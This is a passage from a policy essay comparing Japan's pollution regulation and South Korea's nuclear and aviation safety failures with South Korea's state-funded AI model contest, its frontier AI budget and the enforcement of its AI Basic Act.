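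In 1972 the Yokkaichi court held six companies jointly liable for local residents' asthma. After that, any firm in an industrial district had reason to fear a lawsuit, which made a shared compensation fund look attractive by comparison. In 1973 the Kumamoto court cancelled Chisso's 1959 agreements with patients, and the company agreed to pay each certified patient at least ¥16 million. Chisso could not afford this for long, and from 1978 Kumamoto Prefecture borrowed money to keep it in business so that it could go on paying.

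Local governments had acted before parliament. In 1964 residents and local councils in Mishima and Numazu, near Mount Fuji, stopped a planned petrochemical complex. Tokyo adopted its own pollution ordinance in 1969 without a harmony clause, and national officials objected that a city could not go beyond national law. The OECD thought some local rules were legally doubtful, but nobody challenged them in court. By 1974 prefectures and municipalities employed more than nine in ten of the 13,313 officials working on pollution.

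Politicians also had elections to think about. In 1967 Ryokichi Minobe became governor of Tokyo with Socialist and Communist support, and the ruling Liberal Democrats' share of the national vote fell below half for the first time. The party kept a comfortable majority in parliament, and the 1970 laws passed without a change of government, but nationwide local elections were due in April 1971.

News coverage of pollution also grew, from an average of 14 articles a month in one representative newspaper in 1960 to 124 in 1971. Complaints to local authorities rose from almost none in 1960 to more than 60,000 in 1970. Journalists had not always helped the victims. In 1960 many had enthusiastically reported a chemist's theory that substances called amines, not mercury, had caused the disease at Minamata.

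All these pressures rose together, so no one can say how much each contributed. The OECD also thought public concern would have grown more slowly without the horrifying symptoms of mercury and cadmium poisoning.

### The cost to growth

Japan's growth rate halved after 1970, to about 5.4% a year over the next five years. But oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 and every rich economy slowed, so the figures alone don't show the effect of pollution control. Japanese researchers used economic models to compare growth with and without it, and the OECD collected their results.

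| Model | Policy | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Shishido and Oshizaka | Moderate controls | 0.1% higher in the sixth year |
| Murakami and Tsukui | Remove 75% of five main pollutants | 2.8% lower after 5 years, 0.5% after 10, 3.0% after 15 |
| Murakami and Tsukui | Remove all of them | 3.2% lower after 10 years, 6.5% after 15 |
| Economic Planning Agency | Double the share of investment spent on pollution control | 0.3% lower after 5 years, 2.8% after 10 |

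The largest loss in the table relative to its time span is 2.8% over five years, or about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Most of the estimates are much smaller. In the first model, the money that steelmakers and machinery firms earned from selling pollution equipment made up for what other firms spent. That model leaves out limits on labour and materials, which was unrealistic in a fully employed economy. All three models used poor data on costs, and none counted the benefit of better health. Pollution control probably explains a small part of the slowdown, but the estimates don't support a stronger conclusion.

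The state helped firms meet the cost with cheap loans, its usual tool. In 1975 public lenders provided about ¥320 billion for pollution-control equipment at 7–8% interest, when the market rate was 9.1%. The OECD calculated that the loans and tax breaks together were worth only 2.6% of what firms invested, so firms paid nearly all the cost.

Carmakers protested that nobody could meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides. The government postponed the strictest limit from 1976 to 1978, much as the EU has now postponed parts of its AI Act, but kept it, and the carmakers met it. The OECD observed that officials had set the limits without first studying whether firms could meet them, and that such a study would probably have led to weaker limits. In 1978, however, officials relaxed the air quality standard for nitrogen dioxide after several years of industry complaints.

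### Do countries simply grow first and clean up later?

Another explanation is that Japan regulated more because it had become richer, regardless of its strategy. The OECD argued in its review that demand for clean air rises faster than income. If a 1% rise in income raises what people would pay for clean air by 1.5%, a household whose income doubles would pay 2.8 times as much. Its air would also have become dirtier as its income rose, which adds to the demand.

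In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger tested the wider pattern using measurements from many countries. They found that most kinds of pollution got worse as poor countries grew and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000 a head in 1985 prices. They believed the improvement came mainly from stricter rules, which citizens of richer countries demanded. Governments that instead see the improvement as automatic can conclude that delay does little harm, since growth will pay for the clean-up.

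The timing of Japan's pollution laws fits the pattern, but income does not explain how far the laws went. The OECD figures below are for the mid-1970s.

| Country | Income per head | Firms' investment in pollution control (% of national income) | National income per km² of usable land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4,428 | 1.0 | $6.1 million |
| Netherlands | $5,921 | 0.3 | $3.1 million |
| United States | $7,044 | 0.4 | $0.3 million |
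| Sweden | $8,419 | 0.1 | $1.7 million |

Japan was the poorest of the four countries and spent the largest share. Crowding explains some of this, because Japanese factories stood so close to homes. But the Netherlands was also crowded, and Dutch firms spent less than a third as much. The countries collected these figures differently, so small differences mean little.

Income explains even less about Minamata. Japan was much poorer in 1950, when Shizuoka acted against its shellfish. Kumamoto had equally good evidence in 1957, but a health ministry official advised against using the Act. The same official went beyond the law to import polio vaccine. When a lawyer asked him about the difference, he said there had been no Chisso behind the polio outbreak.

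South Korea industrialised quickly under a government that voters could not remove and judges could rarely restrain, and that government could move the sick villagers of Onsan away. Japanese victims had local politicians who needed their votes and courts that could rule against a powerful company. Even though they could also point to a particular factory and a recognisable disease, they took more than a decade to win. Some of the harms AI regulators are trying to prevent, such as help in making a biological weapon, have no victims yet. If a government weakened the rules against them in order to catch up, there might be nobody to bring a lawsuit until after a disaster.

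## Safety in South Korea's nuclear plants and airlines

At Minamata, victims and local politicians eventually forced the government to act. Relying on victims to force action is worse when one reactor accident or plane crash could kill hundreds of people. South Korea built up its nuclear and airline industries quickly, and its regulators failed in both. Foreign authorities could punish the airlines by limiting their routes, but they had no similar power over nuclear plants, whose electricity was sold at home.

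### From imported reactors to exports

South Korea's first reactor, Kori 1, started up in 1978. The American company Westinghouse built it and handed it over as a finished plant, and Canadian and French suppliers built others. In 1987 the state utility KEPCO chose another American firm, Combustion Engineering, for two reactors at Yonggwang because the firm agreed to transfer its technology. Korean engineers turned that design into a standard reactor, which they built repeatedly, and then into a larger one, the APR1400. In December 2009 a KEPCO consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four APR1400s at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Weeks later the government said it wanted to export 80 reactors by 2030.

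Reactors, like airliners, should get cheaper as more are built to one design. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that South Korea's cost per kilowatt roughly halved between the early 1970s and 2008, while American costs rose steeply. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler accused them of choosing data selectively and hiding the real cost of nuclear power.

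One objection to the figures from Lovering and colleagues is that they are overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. If a reactor costs $4 billion before interest, and the builder borrows at 7% and spends the money evenly, interest adds about $0.8 billion over five years of construction and $1.7 billion over ten. South Korea has built faster than most countries since 1990, so leaving out interest probably understates its cost advantage. A more serious problem is that the figures come from the Korean industry, and outsiders have verified few of them. Recent comparisons still favour South Korea. Roger Pielke quotes a range of $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt for Korean reactors, against nearly $10,000 for a new one in the US state of Georgia.

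### Forged certificates

In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance, after an emergency generator failed to start. According to WISE (2017), an anti-nuclear group, a manager concealed the incident and deleted records, although the law required him to tell the regulator.

That November, KEPCO's nuclear subsidiary, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), discovered that eight suppliers had forged some 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012, mostly to Yonggwang. KHNP said the parts were not critical to safety, but the energy ministry ordered two reactors there to shut down.

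The next forgeries did affect safety equipment. In May 2013 a whistle-blower revealed that control cables in two running reactors had fake certificates (The Diplomat, *South Korea's Nuclear Blues*, 2013). These cables carry signals to safety systems in an accident. To qualify, a sample must keep working after a laboratory exposes it to radiation, heat and steam, and nobody can tell by looking at a cable whether it would pass. The regulator shut both reactors and delayed the start of two more (Ozharovsky, *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down*, 2013). A third reactor, already closed for maintenance, also needed new cables.

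Investigators then checked the paperwork for the whole fleet. They found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. They also found about 2,000 forgeries (0.9%) among 218,000 documents for eight other reactors, some of which were unfinished.

By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, and six of the country's 23 reactors were offline, according to a Reuters story in Euro Weekly News (2013). Courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a combined 253 years in prison. They included Kim Jong-shin, a former head of KHNP, and Park Young-june, a former vice minister for energy. Space War's *S. Korea ex-vice minister charged in nuclear graft probe* (2013) reports that prosecutors had accused Park of taking bribes from Kim and of accepting 50 million won (about $45,000) to favour a bidder for a reactor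 contract.

The shutdowns cost far more than any bribe. A parliamentary audit in 2014 put the loss at 10 trillion won, about $8.4 billion, according to WISE (2019). At $3,000 per kilowatt, that would have paid for two new APR1400s. Construction cost figures do not include this loss.

No Korean reactor had a serious accident because of a part with forged safety documents. Faulty parts caused 128 abrupt shutdowns in the decade to 2013, according to Business Standard's *S Korea finds forged reactor safety documents*, but officials did not say how many of those parts had forged documents.

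### Who was checking the parts

The companies that should have caught the forgeries were close to the people they were checking. JS Cable, which made the suspect cables, needed a report from a testing firm, and the testing firm needed approval from KEPCO's design company. Prosecutors charged officials at the design company with taking bribes from the testing firm, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). KHNP, which bought the cables, belonged to the same state group as the design company. The energy ministry controlled the group and promoted its reactors abroad. Retired officials and managers often took jobs with firms they had dealt with.

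Until 2011 the science ministry both promoted nuclear research and regulated reactor safety, much as its successor both funds and regulates AI. In October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima disaster, the government moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. The commission had the power to stop a reactor and used it in May 2013, just before the summer peak in electricity demand.

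Independence did not help the commission find the problem. Four months after the commission opened, managers at Kori hid the blackout from it, and it learned about the cables from a tip-off. Its powers mainly covered the plant operator until 2014, when parliament extended its inspections to suppliers and testing firms. The government also brought in Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, to review certificates, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea grants first new nuclear project since fake certifications*. The energy scholar Philip Andrews-Speed later concluded that the country had only partly solved its problems, according to WISE (2020).

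### The crash at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 approached Guam, an American island in the Pacific, at night and in rain. The radio beam that guides pilots down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to control their height by following a chart. The localizer, a separate beam that helps pilots line up with the runway, still worked. The captain descended too early, and the plane hit a hill about three nautical miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

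American investigators blamed the captain's poor briefing and flying, and the other two crew members' failure to challenge him. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report*, Korean Air had crews practise one approach without a height beam five times in the simulator and three others only once each, then tested them on the approach they had repeated.

The South Korean government had two inspectors for Korean Air's flight operations. Neither was qualified on any aircraft the airline flew, and both also had to supervise its rival, Asiana. Korean Air's own pilots carried out most of the tests on its larger planes, and the government often relied on the airline to report that it had fixed a problem.

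| Airline | Aircraft lost | Departures (millions) | Losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines | 0 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Delta | 1 | 9.61 | 0.10 |
| United | 2 | 7.27 | 0.27 |
| Asiana | 1 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| Korean Air | 6 | 1.25 | 4.79 |
| China Airlines (Taiwan) | 5 | 0.43 | 11.74 |

The numbers are so small that one crash more or less would change some of the rates a lot. Even so, Korean Air lost aircraft almost 50 times as often as Delta.

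American officials had also made mistakes. The FAA, the aviation regulator, had switched off most of a ground system at Guam that could have warned controllers 64 seconds before impact. In 1996 it had given South Korea its top rating for aviation oversight, which covered the country's laws, inspectors and records, not the airlines themselves. The investigators found the rating programme "not adequate" for judging whether foreign airlines were safe, according to their findings reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

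### Lost partners and the 2001 downgrade

Korean Air's partners reacted before the American regulator did. In April 1999 one of its cargo planes crashed after taking off from Shanghai, killing the crew of three and at least four people on the ground. Delta had defended Korean Air two days earlier, but it suspended joint ticket sales the day after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Suspends Pact With Korean Air*. Air France and Air Canada did the same, and the US Defense Department stopped its staff from flying with the airline. Korean Air changed its president and announced a $200 million safety programme. Jeziorski linked the programme to the airline's hope of winning its partners back. Korean Air hired more foreign pilots, gave its pilots English lessons, and paid a company part-owned by Boeing to run its flight training. A former Delta executive took charge of flight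 safety.

The government moved more slowly. In 2000 South Korea met 79.79% of the standards in an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global rules for aviation, and ranked 53rd of 162 countries. In May 2001 the FAA found ten problems that officials had not fixed since its visit the year before, according to Lewis. The FAA warned that it might lower the country's safety rating, but The Korea Herald's *FAA Upgrades Korea’s Safety Rating* (2001) says officials did little until it did.

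On 17 August 2001 the FAA put South Korea in Category 2, meaning that the country's oversight fell short of ICAO's minimum standards. *Federal Aviation Administration Lowers Korea's Safety Rating* (2001) explains that Korean airlines could keep their existing American flights but could not add or change any. Flight International reported that Asiana lost its partnership with American Airlines and expected to lose 120 billion won ($90 million) in revenue, and that the transport minister lost his job.

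Parliament passed a new aviation law that made ICAO's standards enforceable and created an independent board to investigate accidents. Officials wrote or revised 20 technical manuals and hired more experts. The FAA restored the top rating on 6 December, less than four months after lowering it. In 2002 the ministry set up a separate headquarters for aviation safety. It prepared for ICAO's next audit with mock inspections of all 976 items, and the country scored 98.89%, according to *Significance of Korea's Aviation Organization Development* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2015).

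Korean Air's last fatal crash was in December 1999, when a cargo plane came down near London. Since then it has written off one aircraft, an Airbus that overran a runway in the Philippines in 2022 with no deaths. An Asiana crash at San Francisco killed three people in 2013. The FAA's downgrade cannot fully explain Korean Air's record, because the last fatal crash was 20 months before the downgrade and flying became safer in most countries over the same period. Pressure from the partner airlines fits the timing better. The downgrade had a clearer effect on the government, which within weeks changed laws it had left alone for a year.

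### Do foreign markets enforce safety?

Korean Air needed American passengers, partners and airports, and outsiders controlled its access to them. Each time they decided against the airline, it soon lost money, and it could win the business back by making changes that foreigners could check. The government's export targets had once put similar pressure on carmakers. By contrast, forging cable test results cost the supplier nothing for years, and when the reactors shut, most of the cost fell on the state utility and its customers.

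But foreigners were no better than Koreans at finding hidden problems. The FAA gave South Korea its top rating the year before the Guam crash. The UAE chose KEPCO six years after the parts forgeries began, and faulty parts reached Barakah. Howard Neilson-Sewell, a Canadian adviser there, told MIT Technology Review that the Emiratis "lost complete faith in the Korean supply chain", according to the blog Law in Action. By then they were building reactors that they would run for decades, so they could not drop KEPCO as easily as Delta had dropped Korean Air. Their contract also penalised KEPCO if Shin Kori 3, the first APR1400 in South Korea, was not running by September 2015. This gave KEPCO a reason to hurry, but it still replaced the reactor's cables and missed the date.

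Another, simpler explanation for the difference is that plane crashes are public, while the false certificates stayed hidden until someone revealed them. The domestic regulator then shut two reactors at great cost, so foreign pressure is not the only thing that can make a government act.

A crash at Muan in December 2024 helps to separate these explanations, because it involved a part of aviation that foreign airlines and regulators had little influence over. A Jeju Air plane landed on its belly, ran off the runway and hit a concrete embankment supporting the localizer antennas, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. International standards say such supports should break easily. State auditors found that the transport ministry had built the embankment to save on earthworks, and had approved 14 substandard structures at eight airports, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jeju Air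 crash*. Some of these approvals had stood for up to 22 years, according to AVweb's *Audit Ties Noncompliant Airport Structures To Jeju Air Crash*, so they were in force when the country scored 98.89%. A simulation for the government found that all 179 could have survived without the embankment, according to China Daily (2026).

The ministry was again responsible for both building airports and certifying their safety. In August 2026 police asked prosecutors to charge seven of its officials over statements after the crash that the structures met the rules, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *무안공항 로컬라이저 규정 위반 알고도 ‘문제없다’…국토부 공무원 7명 송치* (2026) reports that police believe the officials knew this was untrue. Nobody has been convicted, and investigators have not announced a formal cause of the crash. But the case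 suggests that the 2001 reforms worked best on what foreigners inspected and could penalise.

### Who could play the FAA's part for AI

No authority rates how well other countries regulate AI and restricts sales by developers from those that regulate it badly. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It applies to foreign developers who sell in Europe and lets the European Commission restrict a model, so a South Korean or Emirati company that wanted European customers would have to satisfy an outside regulator. But the Commission judges the model and its developer rather than the developer's home government, and it is also funding Europe's own effort to catch up.

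The FAA could rely on standards that nearly every country had accepted, and on aviation agreements that let either side suspend an airline that breaks the rules (FAA guidance describes the usual clause). AI has no comparable standards or agreements. If governments wrote some, they could model them on Category 2. A regulator could let customers keep using a country's existing models but block new ones until that country's government had qualified testers and the power to inspect developers. Governments are more likely to carry out this threat than the threat of a total ban, which would also hurt their own businesses.

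It would not work on a model that only the developer's own government uses, or on an open-weight model after its release. Haydn Belfield's proposal to make chip supplies depend on safety rules could reach those developers, because they need chips wherever their customers are.

Whoever took on the job would have to run its own tests, because developers write most of the safety reports on their own models. A foreign regulator that only read those reports would know as little as the Emiratis did when they accepted the certificates for their Korean parts.

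## South Korea's state-backed AI models and its AI Basic Act

South Korea's science ministry pays for the country's national AI models, picks the companies that build them, and enforces the AI Basic Act, the law meant to keep such models safe. Its predecessor had the same double role of promoter and regulator in nuclear power until 2011.

In June 2025 the ministry launched a contest to build a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Over the next 18 months it dropped three of the six teams, concluded that the contest was too small to reach the frontier, and obtained about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a much bigger project. This is the closest current equivalent to South Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s, except that the state is providing chips instead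 of cheap loans.

### Five teams and a rule about borrowed weights

The ministry named five teams in August 2025: Naver Cloud, from the country's biggest internet company; the telephone company SK Telecom; LG's AI laboratory; the start-up Upstage; and NC AI, from a games company (Werner, 2025, *South Korea Selects Five Elite Teams for National AI Foundation Model Project*). The state lent them Nvidia chips and supplied data. Judges would drop the weakest team in each of three rounds, and the last two would keep their support until the end of 2027. The 95% target kept moving because the ministry measured it against models released in the previous six months.

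*From Developmental State to Platform State*, a research note on South Korea's AI policy, describes a state that provides digital infrastructure, data and standards and leaves innovation to private firms. The contest fits that description, but it also included a threat to withdraw support, which the older South Korean system relied on. By the second half of 2026 each team had about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which the state rented for about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

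The ministry had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. NC AI scored below the benchmark minimum. Naver passed the benchmarks but broke a rule about originality. One of its models used a vision encoder, a component that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can use. Digital Today reports that Naver had adapted some of the encoder's trained weights from one made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

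Alibaba's licence allowed this. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister for science, said teams could use open-source designs but had to discard the existing weights and train new ones on their own data, because the project was meant to give South Korean firms experience of building a model from the start. That rule is stricter than the ones the country applied to its earlier industries. Samsung and Hyundai learned a great deal from foreign designs and parts, but they had to sell their products abroad, which gave them a reason to replace what they had borrowed with something better. The AI teams did not have to sell abroad.

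The ministry then opened a replacement place and let the two losers apply for it. Motif Technologies, a start-up, won it in February. Ryu said the aim was never simply to end up with two winners, and that he wanted as many companies as possible to use the chips. Letting eliminated teams reapply weakens the threat of elimination a little. But the ministry still removed Naver, one of the country's strongest AI developers, before anyone knew how the contest would turn out. Evidence of this kind was hard to find in the older cases. Naver could bear the loss better than most because it has its own data centres.

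### Why the top model on the benchmarks came last

Four teams submitted models for the August round, and the ministry scored each model out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, with 25 from an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from around the world, and 15 from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a South Korean government body. Expert reviewers could award up to 35 points and users up to 25, split between people who work with AI (15) and the general public (10). *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full results, and *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives the raw index scores.

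| Team | Raw score on the outside index | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the outside index, the highest of any model from a country except the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry still eliminated it, and Ryu said that its technology was outstanding but that it scored lower on usability and practical application.

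The scoring formula mattered as much as the judges did. The ministry divided each raw index score by four to get a mark out of 25, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4 points. No team's raw score was above 47, so none earned even half of the 25 points. If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share, with expert and user marks and weights unchanged, Motif would have finished on about 78.9 and LG on about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated.

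An index alone can mislead, because developers can train a model to do well on known tests. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, notes that such scores miss much of what models do when they carry out tasks by themselves. Both the professionals and the public gave Motif the lowest marks, and their ratings are closer to a customer's judgement than a benchmark score is. But they were comparing four South Korean models and paying for none of them, while a company abroad could compare each one with a free Chinese model. The marks for practical application also favoured firms that already had customers. Lee reports that the ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its links with the web portal Daum and a domestic chipmaker.

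In practice, the state followed its own judges. An outside test carried some weight, but far less than foreign buyers did for Hyundai in the 1980s. The ministry designed the formula with the teams, gave them the final version before the round, and says none objected.

The government was slow to publish its full evaluation results. On 18 August it announced only which teams had advanced. Two days later it named the best team in each category, and on 27 August, after Motif asked for full disclosure and the other teams agreed, it published every score. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) links the release to complaints about secrecy. That month the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the evaluation system "lagging behind global standards".

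### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

On the day the ministry dropped Motif, its officials also questioned dividing chips among several teams and were considering a single large model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Ryu later said he had asked the companies and outside experts whether the teams could catch up if the state gave each one more chips. They agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources.

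Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters in October that South Korea could not keep up with frontier models at about 1,000 chips a team, and that investment had to be on a completely different scale. He said the state-backed model contest would continue and choose its two finalists, and a separate frontier project would start in 2027. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"* (안, 2026) gives his answers in full.

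Ryu traced the change to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. The June cut-off probably did not create the project, though it may have strengthened the case for it. According to one lawmaker, the ministry had sent a draft of the budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, two weeks before the American order.

About 82% of the proposed money would go on American chips, which Washington could withhold. The government's September proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, 0.8 trillion for about a trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), and 25 billion for training researchers, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). The total is 4.675 trillion won, which some reports give as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7, and is nearly nine times the contest's 2025 budget.

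Private investors must also contribute. Ryu said their share would correspond to the state's, while an opposition lawmaker put it at 11 trillion won and the whole project at about 16 trillion won ($12 billion). Even that total is less than 3% of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project.

Ryu thought South Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and matching private money, but he called equaling the American companies unrealistic. He dropped the 95% target for the new project as too vague. The new aim is easier to check, since anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model beside the South Korean one. But success would give the country a model roughly as good as one it could already download for free.

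The money would buy protection in case Chinese firms stop publishing their weights or American firms stop selling access. It would also buy the expertise to build the next model. That may be worth $3.5 billion to South Korea, which faces a threat from North Korea and uses AI in its defence. It would be worth much less if the leading Chinese models pulled ahead while the project was still hiring.

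Several South Korean observers doubted the plan. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicted that if the country had a frontier model, companies and public bodies would use it instead of the contest winners' models, and he questioned why the contest should continue. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the contest was itself meant to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed since 2025, writing that American and Chinese models were already advancing then and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

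The two timetables also overlap awkwardly. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project in December 2026, as soon as parliament approved the budget, but will choose the contest's finalists only in mid-February 2027. It expects to pick the recipients of the new money as early as that month and to start work in March. In *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* (이, 2026), one of the contest's expert judges said that companies were bound to be confused. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), each finalist can either join the new project or keep its 1,000 chips and adapt its model for particular industries.

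The new plan also changes the relationship between the state and the firms. In the contest, the ministry could drop a team and still have others. If it puts everything into one project, people will expect it to rescue that project if it struggles. The state will also buy shares, where previously it gave support outright. The public would share in any profits, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment first. But closing a failing project would be harder, because the state would have to write off its own shares. If private investors put in money because they expect a return, they could supply some of the missing discipline, much as Japanese chipmakers did when they paid 60% of the cost of their joint project.

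### Parliament's objections and the December vote

At a hearing on 23 October, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said that the government might press companies into contributing the 11 trillion won, and that a firm with 16 trillion won of capital could become a monopoly for whichever group received it. He also complained that the ministry had produced no internal proposal document for a project of this size and would not release the May budget draft. According to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*, the minister, Bae, replied that the president had not ordered the project, that officials had kept minutes of only some planning meetings, and that he had handed over every official record. The finance authorities opposed releasing the draft, but lawmakers could read it in person.

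Bae also explained why the plan had changed. The ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the contest's two finalists, but a jump from 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so it switched to an open call and to buying shares. This was a sensible response, and Bae had to answer questions of a kind that Park Chung-hee never faced, but the missing minutes are a problem. Without them, a court could hardly tell whether officials had chosen a company on its merits or for political reasons like those suspected in the Kukje case.

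The money comes from a new Future Response Fund, which can make loans and buy shares as well as give grants. Parliament passed the law creating it on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions (Edaily, *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인*, 2026). That night it also passed the 2027 budget, by 181 votes to 34. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안* (조, 2026) reports that the parties cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion and reduced the share that the fund can reallocate by itself from 30% to 20%. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party objected that committee review of the fund had in effect stopped and that the two main parties' leaders had settled the final terms behind closed doors.

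The science ministry's AI budget survived the cuts, at 9.4 trillion won, about 85% more than in 2026, including 4.6 trillion for the top-tier model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). Some of the rest will create customers for domestic models. A 250 billion won scheme will offer everyone in the country a chatbot based on South Korean models, with room for 10 million users a day. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, urged the government to become the first customer of domestic AI companies so that they could build up a sales record. In the 1960s, export targets were meant to balance guaranteed buyers at home, but the AI budget has no equivalent targets.

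### What the AI Basic Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to one, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act both promotes and regulates the industry. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* divides the Act's obligations into three areas. Companies that use AI for decisions about loans, hiring or medical care must be able to explain how they make those decisions and have a person supervise them. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are using AI and label what it produces. Developers of the most powerful models must manage the safety risks.

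Article 32 sets duties for powerful models, and the science ministry's rules fill in the detail. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a draft notice applies these duties to systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more that also meet certain risk criteria. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents, and report to the ministry by set deadlines.

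The threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, probably excluded the contest's models:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If a B200 chip completes about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a team with 1,000 of them would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in six months, an eighth of the threshold. This is a rough estimate, because the teams also have their own computers. Ten thousand chips of the same speed would pass the threshold in under five months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. The developer in which the state plans to buy shares could therefore be the first South Korean company with these duties. Until then, the duties fall mainly on foreign companies, because the rules also cover conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market.

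The AI Basic Act's penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), less than a tenth of what the 2027 budget allots for each new chip. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), grounds for a fine include disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and, for a foreign company, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea.

The Ministry of Science and ICT is not yet collecting fines. In November 2025 it announced a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The US International Trade Administration says the ministry is also postponing most investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. This exception comes too late for frontier models, because the safety duties are supposed to prevent those deaths.

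Companies pressed the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The duties have been law since January, and the ministry has published guidelines on how to meet them, including one on the safety of advanced AI. Critics see little difference between the grace period and a suspension. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites ministry documents that describe the grace period's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government changed the name of the Act's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee.

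Whether the grace period counts as catch-up pressure depends on the ministry's reason for it. The ministry said that companies needed time to prepare, which is a normal reason to give for a grace period under a new law. But it has also described its approach as minimum regulation, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) says that its priority is industrial growth rather than punishment. If the ministry ends the grace period on schedule, it will resemble the delay that Japan's carmakers won before they had to meet their emissions limit.

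### Amendments since January

The changes that have become law so far mostly help the industry. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and the state must support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). 이 (2026) reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* that a further amendment in October requires public projects that build training data to share it through a central hub.

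Lawmakers have also proposed stricter rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August to amend the Act. One, from the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the governing party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may do. Others would loosen the Act, for example by exempting minor photo editing from the labelling rule. In August, most of the nine bills were still with the science committee.

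Business groups want more exemptions. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes and complained that the Act treats AI used only inside a company like a service for customers. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer who advises companies on the Act, reads the current text more narrowly. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), he writes that a firm is not covered merely because its staff use AI to summarise documents.

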